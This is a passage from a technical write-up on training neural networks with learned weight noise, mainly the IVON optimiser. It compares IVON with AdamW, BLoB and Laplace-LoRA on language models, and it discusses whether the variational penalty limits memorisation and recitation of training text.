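Shen and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier work and chose IVON's by grid search on a smaller model, which may favour IVON a little. IVON's training loss was as low as AdamW's or lower. A penalty that helped by preventing memorisation would normally raise the training loss, so IVON's gains seem to come more from better optimisation.

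The penalty weight for GPT-2 is less certain. Shen and colleagues don't list λ among the settings for these runs, but their general rule is λ ≈ N. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, β is about 1 if N counts tokens, but about 1,000 if N counts passages of about 1,000 tokens each.

### Why the full penalty does not cause underfitting here

The full penalty usually makes networks with independent Gaussian noise underfit, yet IVON trains well at a nominal β of 1. An ablation in which Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with different starting values for the curvature, h₀, suggests a reason. The formula in step 6 converts each value into a starting width for the noise.

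| Starting curvature h₀ | Starting width of the noise | Test accuracy | Test loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 91.7% | 0.278 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 |

With the widest starting noise, the loss is ln 10, so the network learned nothing. The objective doesn't contain h₀, so the starting value would not matter if training reached the minimum.

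With the published CIFAR-10 settings, training stays far from the minimum of the objective. The prior has a width of 0.32. The running average of the curvature changes so slowly that 13.5% of its starting value remains after all 200,000 training steps. At h₀ = 0.5, that remainder alone keeps every weight's noise width below about 0.017, unless the later curvature estimates average less than zero. Each weight then adds at least 2.4 nats to the weight cost, or about 657,000 nats for the network's 272,000 weights. The 50,000 labels contain only 115,000 nats, so a network that guessed the labels, with its weights near the prior, would have a much lower total.

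IVON follows the gradient of the β = 1 objective but stops long before the penalty takes full effect. Unused weights keep narrow noise, as they do under a mixture prior, but here they still add to the weight cost. This is calculated from the settings, without measuring the weight cost.

Language models have far more data per weight, so the penalty is smaller relative to the loss. In the GPT-2 runs, the same remainder keeps each width below about a nineteenth of the prior's width, whatever λ is. That means at least 2.5 nats of information per weight, or 1.9 billion nats for the largest model. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so this would come to about 0.2 nats per token if N counts tokens, compared with a loss of 2.5 nats per token. A larger network can easily reduce its loss enough to justify its extra weights.

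### Noise on low-rank adapters

Most people who fine-tune a language model don't train all its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices, adds to each a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. For a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 48,000 numbers instead of 9 million. If the noise and penalty cover only these adapters, the penalty limits only what the model stores during fine-tuning.

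BLoB, a 2024 method, trains the adapters with Bayes by Backprop. It puts noise on A but not B, and uses a version of Flipout. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024), Cong, Daheim and colleagues replaced AdamW with IVON and put noise on both A and B. With Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and the calibration error fell by 4.6.

*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to Llama-3.2-3B on six sets of common-sense questions. The results below are averages over the six sets. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around adapters already trained with AdamW.

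| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, average of 10 draws | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, average of 10 draws | 80.7% | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON has the best accuracy, but BLoB and Laplace-LoRA have better calibration and lower loss than IVON. Noise adds little to the training time. An IVON step took 1.5 milliseconds, on top of 167 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes.

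The AdamW baseline overfits badly. On WinoGrande-S, the smallest set, it answered 70.3% of the two-way questions correctly, but its loss was 3.27 nats, compared with 0.69 for giving both answers equal probability. Training ran without weight decay for 5,000 steps of eight questions each, so it went through the 640 training questions more than sixty times. IVON's mean weights lowered the loss to 1.43, still about twice that of guessing, so the noise reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

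The penalty on information is very unlikely to have caused this improvement. Cong and colleagues set λ to 500,000 for WinoGrande-S, which makes β about 0.0013 and the posterior very cold. With that β, memorising a binary label, which contains 0.69 nats, lowers the objective unless it adds more than about 540 nats to the KL term. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, λ was 5 million and the training sets had between 2,500 and 364,000 examples, so β was between 0.0005 and 0.07.

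Cong and colleagues also set to zero the 10% of adapter weights with the widest noise. This improved calibration and sometimes accuracy, and it worked better than removing weights at random. The IVON results on the common-sense questions include this pruning, so the table does not show the effect of the noise alone. On GLUE, IVON scored 88.1 with mean weights and no pruning, while AdamW scored 87.6.

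The last test in this group used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion weights wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the most common final answer was scored. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights and 68.7% with answers from four draws of the weights. With 512 answers per problem, the gain over AdamW grew to 3.7 percentage points. That result required pruning, probably because draws of the least certain weights can damage a model.

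The results for IVON are less favourable in full fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a language model with 440 million weights, on eight GLUE tasks, and IVON beat their own AdamW runs on six. But DeBERTaV3's developers had published AdamW scores that equalled or exceeded IVON's on all eight tasks, and Shen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores.

### Low-rank weights from the start, and an objective without the KL term

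In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) apply the low-rank idea to whole networks trained from scratch. They write every weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, add independent Gaussian noise to both, and train with Bayes by Backprop under the mixture prior. Entries in the same row or column of the full matrix share factors, so their noise is correlated.

Factorising a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix at rank 15 leaves 30,000 noisy numbers instead of a million. At 1.93 nats each, their penalty is 58,000 nats, less than the 138,000 nats in the MNIST labels, so fitting the data can now reduce the loss by more than the penalty adds. Toure and Stephens also derive a PAC-Bayes bound whose penalty term grows with the square root of this smaller number of noisy values.

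The experiments covered fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks on tables, text, time series and images. The low-rank version often had higher accuracy and lower test loss than Bayes by Backprop with full weight matrices. It was competitive with ensembles of five ordinary networks, which use up to 33 times as many trained parameters, though the ensembles sometimes had a lower test loss.

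Toure and Stephens argue from the shape of the matrix that the shared factors prevent "local memorization", since changing one weight means changing a whole row or column. But a low-rank layer can still store labels in its factors, and only a test with random labels would show how many.

*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) removes the KL divergence from the training loss. The method draws weights from q and adjusts q so that the slope of its log-density matches the slope of the log-posterior at those points. A second term keeps each new q close to the previous one. Kim scales the method to vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models), but evaluates the large networks with the usual variational objective. If the loss is a parabola and the noise is independent, matching slopes gives the same noise widths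 as the standard objective, so the method does not limit memorisation more strongly.

### Which ingredient produces the gains

Training with learned noise differs from ordinary training in three ways: it penalises information in the weights, it perturbs the weights, and it lets predictions be averaged over several sampled networks. Comparing predictions from the mean weights with predictions averaged over many samples isolates the effect of averaging. The table uses this comparison to split IVON's gain over the baseline, which is AdamW for Llama and SGD for the image classifiers.

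| Network and data | Accuracy gain with mean weights | Further gain from averaging | Change in loss with mean weights | Further change from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | +0.67 | +0.16 | −0.033 | −0.015 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | +1.02 | +0.27 | −0.035 | −0.248 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | +0.05 | +0.63 | +0.201 | −0.372 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | +0.67 | +0.18 | −0.032 | −0.037 |
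| Llama-3.2-3B, six question sets | +1.3 | −0.1 | −0.94 | −0.15 |

In four of the five rows, the mean weights already give nearly all the accuracy gain, so that gain comes from training. Averaging mainly improves the loss and calibration. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights had a higher loss than SGD, and IVON did better only with averaging.

Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, studied the noise without the penalty. Gradient descent with step size ρ is stable on a parabola only while the curvature is below 2/ρ. In deep networks, the curvature in the sharpest direction tends to climb to about this limit and hover there, a behaviour called the edge of stability. Weight noise lowers the limit. On a parabola with curvature c, the loss falls on average at the next step only if

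$$\frac{\rho c}{2}+\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2c^3}{2Sa}<1$$

where σ is the width of the noise, S the number of draws averaged in each step, and a the squared gradient at the mean. With ρ = 0.1 and no noise, the limit is 20. With σ = 0.1, one draw and a = 1, it drops to 10. With 100 draws it is 19.3. Noise therefore makes sharp valleys unstable, and training ends in a flatter region.

Ghosh and colleagues confirmed this using noise of the same fixed width on every weight and learning only the means. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all ended with lower curvature and higher test accuracy than with plain gradient descent. The same happened on SVHN and FashionMNIST. Training included no weight penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the improvement.

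The noise seems to help mostly through the random error it adds to the updates, rather than by smoothing the loss. Averaging more draws of the noise reduces that error and brings each update closer to the gradient of a smoothed loss. If smoothing were the main benefit, more draws should give flatter solutions, but in the fully connected network they gave sharper ones. However, these experiments used the whole training set for every step. Ordinary training with small batches already has random errors that favour flat regions, so fixed noise may add less there.

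Learning the widths probably helps too, as Yang and colleagues' comparison with fixed widths suggested. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues changed only the curvature estimate and got 88.8% accuracy with squared minibatch gradients, against 92.6% with IVON's own estimate. The curvature estimate sets the step size as well as the widths, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the widths.

The evidence that the penalty limits the information in the weights is the weakest of the three. The penalty was negligible in the adapters, did not take full effect in the CIFAR networks and did not raise the training loss of GPT-2. In IVON, it still keeps the noise from vanishing. In these networks, β is better understood as a control on the amount of noise than as a limit on what the weights store. A direct test would be to train large networks that differ only in β and count the examples each memorised.

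### Memorised text

Shen and colleagues measured perplexity, accuracy and calibration, and Cong and colleagues added tests of reasoning and code. None of their experiments measured how much training text a model can recite, so the evidence for or against using learned noise to reduce recitation is indirect.

Part of that evidence is the limit on how much a model can store. Morris and colleagues measured this limit at 3.6 bits per weight, which gives the largest GPT-2 model above a capacity of 2.8 billion bits, or about 350 megabytes. The 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText take about 33 billion bits to encode at that model's perplexity. The model could therefore store at most about a twelfth of its training text word for word, even if it used its whole capacity. Morris and colleagues also found that memorisation of particular passages falls once the training data exceed the capacity, as the model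 begins to generalise.

Capacity does not determine which passages a model memorises, and a penalty at β = 1 would do little to stop it memorising repeated ones. Suppose a software licence of 1,000 tokens would take 2,500 nats to encode without memorisation. If it appears once in the training text, storing it reduces the data term of the loss by 2,500 nats and adds at least as much to the weight term, so the total loss does not fall. If it appears 100 times, storing it reduces the data term by 250,000 nats. Assuming efficient storage, β would have to be around 100 for forgetting the licence to give a lower loss. Such a penalty would also remove any fact that the text mentions fewer than about 100 times.

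In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) split the weight matrices of trained transformers into directions and ranked them by the curvature of the loss, averaged over many examples. Memorising one passage creates sharp curvature for that passage, but each passage uses different directions. The directions that hold recited text therefore have low average curvature, while those the model uses for general language have high average curvature.

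Merullo and colleagues then removed the directions with low average curvature. This suppressed recitation of memorised passages, including ones the method had not targeted, more effectively than a recent unlearning method did, and left the model with a lower perplexity. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a text in the prompt, but it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without such a text. Those two skills seem to depend on narrow directions like those removed, whether or not the model had memorised the particular answers.

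IVON gives the widest noise to weights with low average curvature, and those are the directions that Merullo and colleagues deleted. This suggests that learned noise should weaken recitation, though that is only an inference. By the same reasoning, noise strong enough to erase memorised passages would probably also damage factual recall and arithmetic.

The effect may well be weaker than in the editing experiments. IVON adds noise to each weight separately, whereas the directions deleted in those experiments combine many weights. Its slow running average also keeps the noise narrow everywhere. In addition, Merullo and colleagues edited models after training, when the models could no longer adjust. A network that trains with noise from the start can store a frequently repeated passage in a few precise weights if doing so lowers the loss on the data enough.

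Shen and colleagues used the widths learned by IVON to estimate how much each prediction would change if its training example were removed, which resembles Feldman's definition of memorisation. On ImageNet, a loss computed from these estimates closely tracked the loss on unseen images throughout training. The same estimate made with AdamW fell towards zero, nearer to the training loss. The images with the highest sensitivity were mostly unusual or mislabelled, such as one labelled "great white shark" that shows a woman's face more prominently than the shark. Learned widths can therefore help find the examples that a network depends on individually, even where the penalty does not stop it from memorising them.
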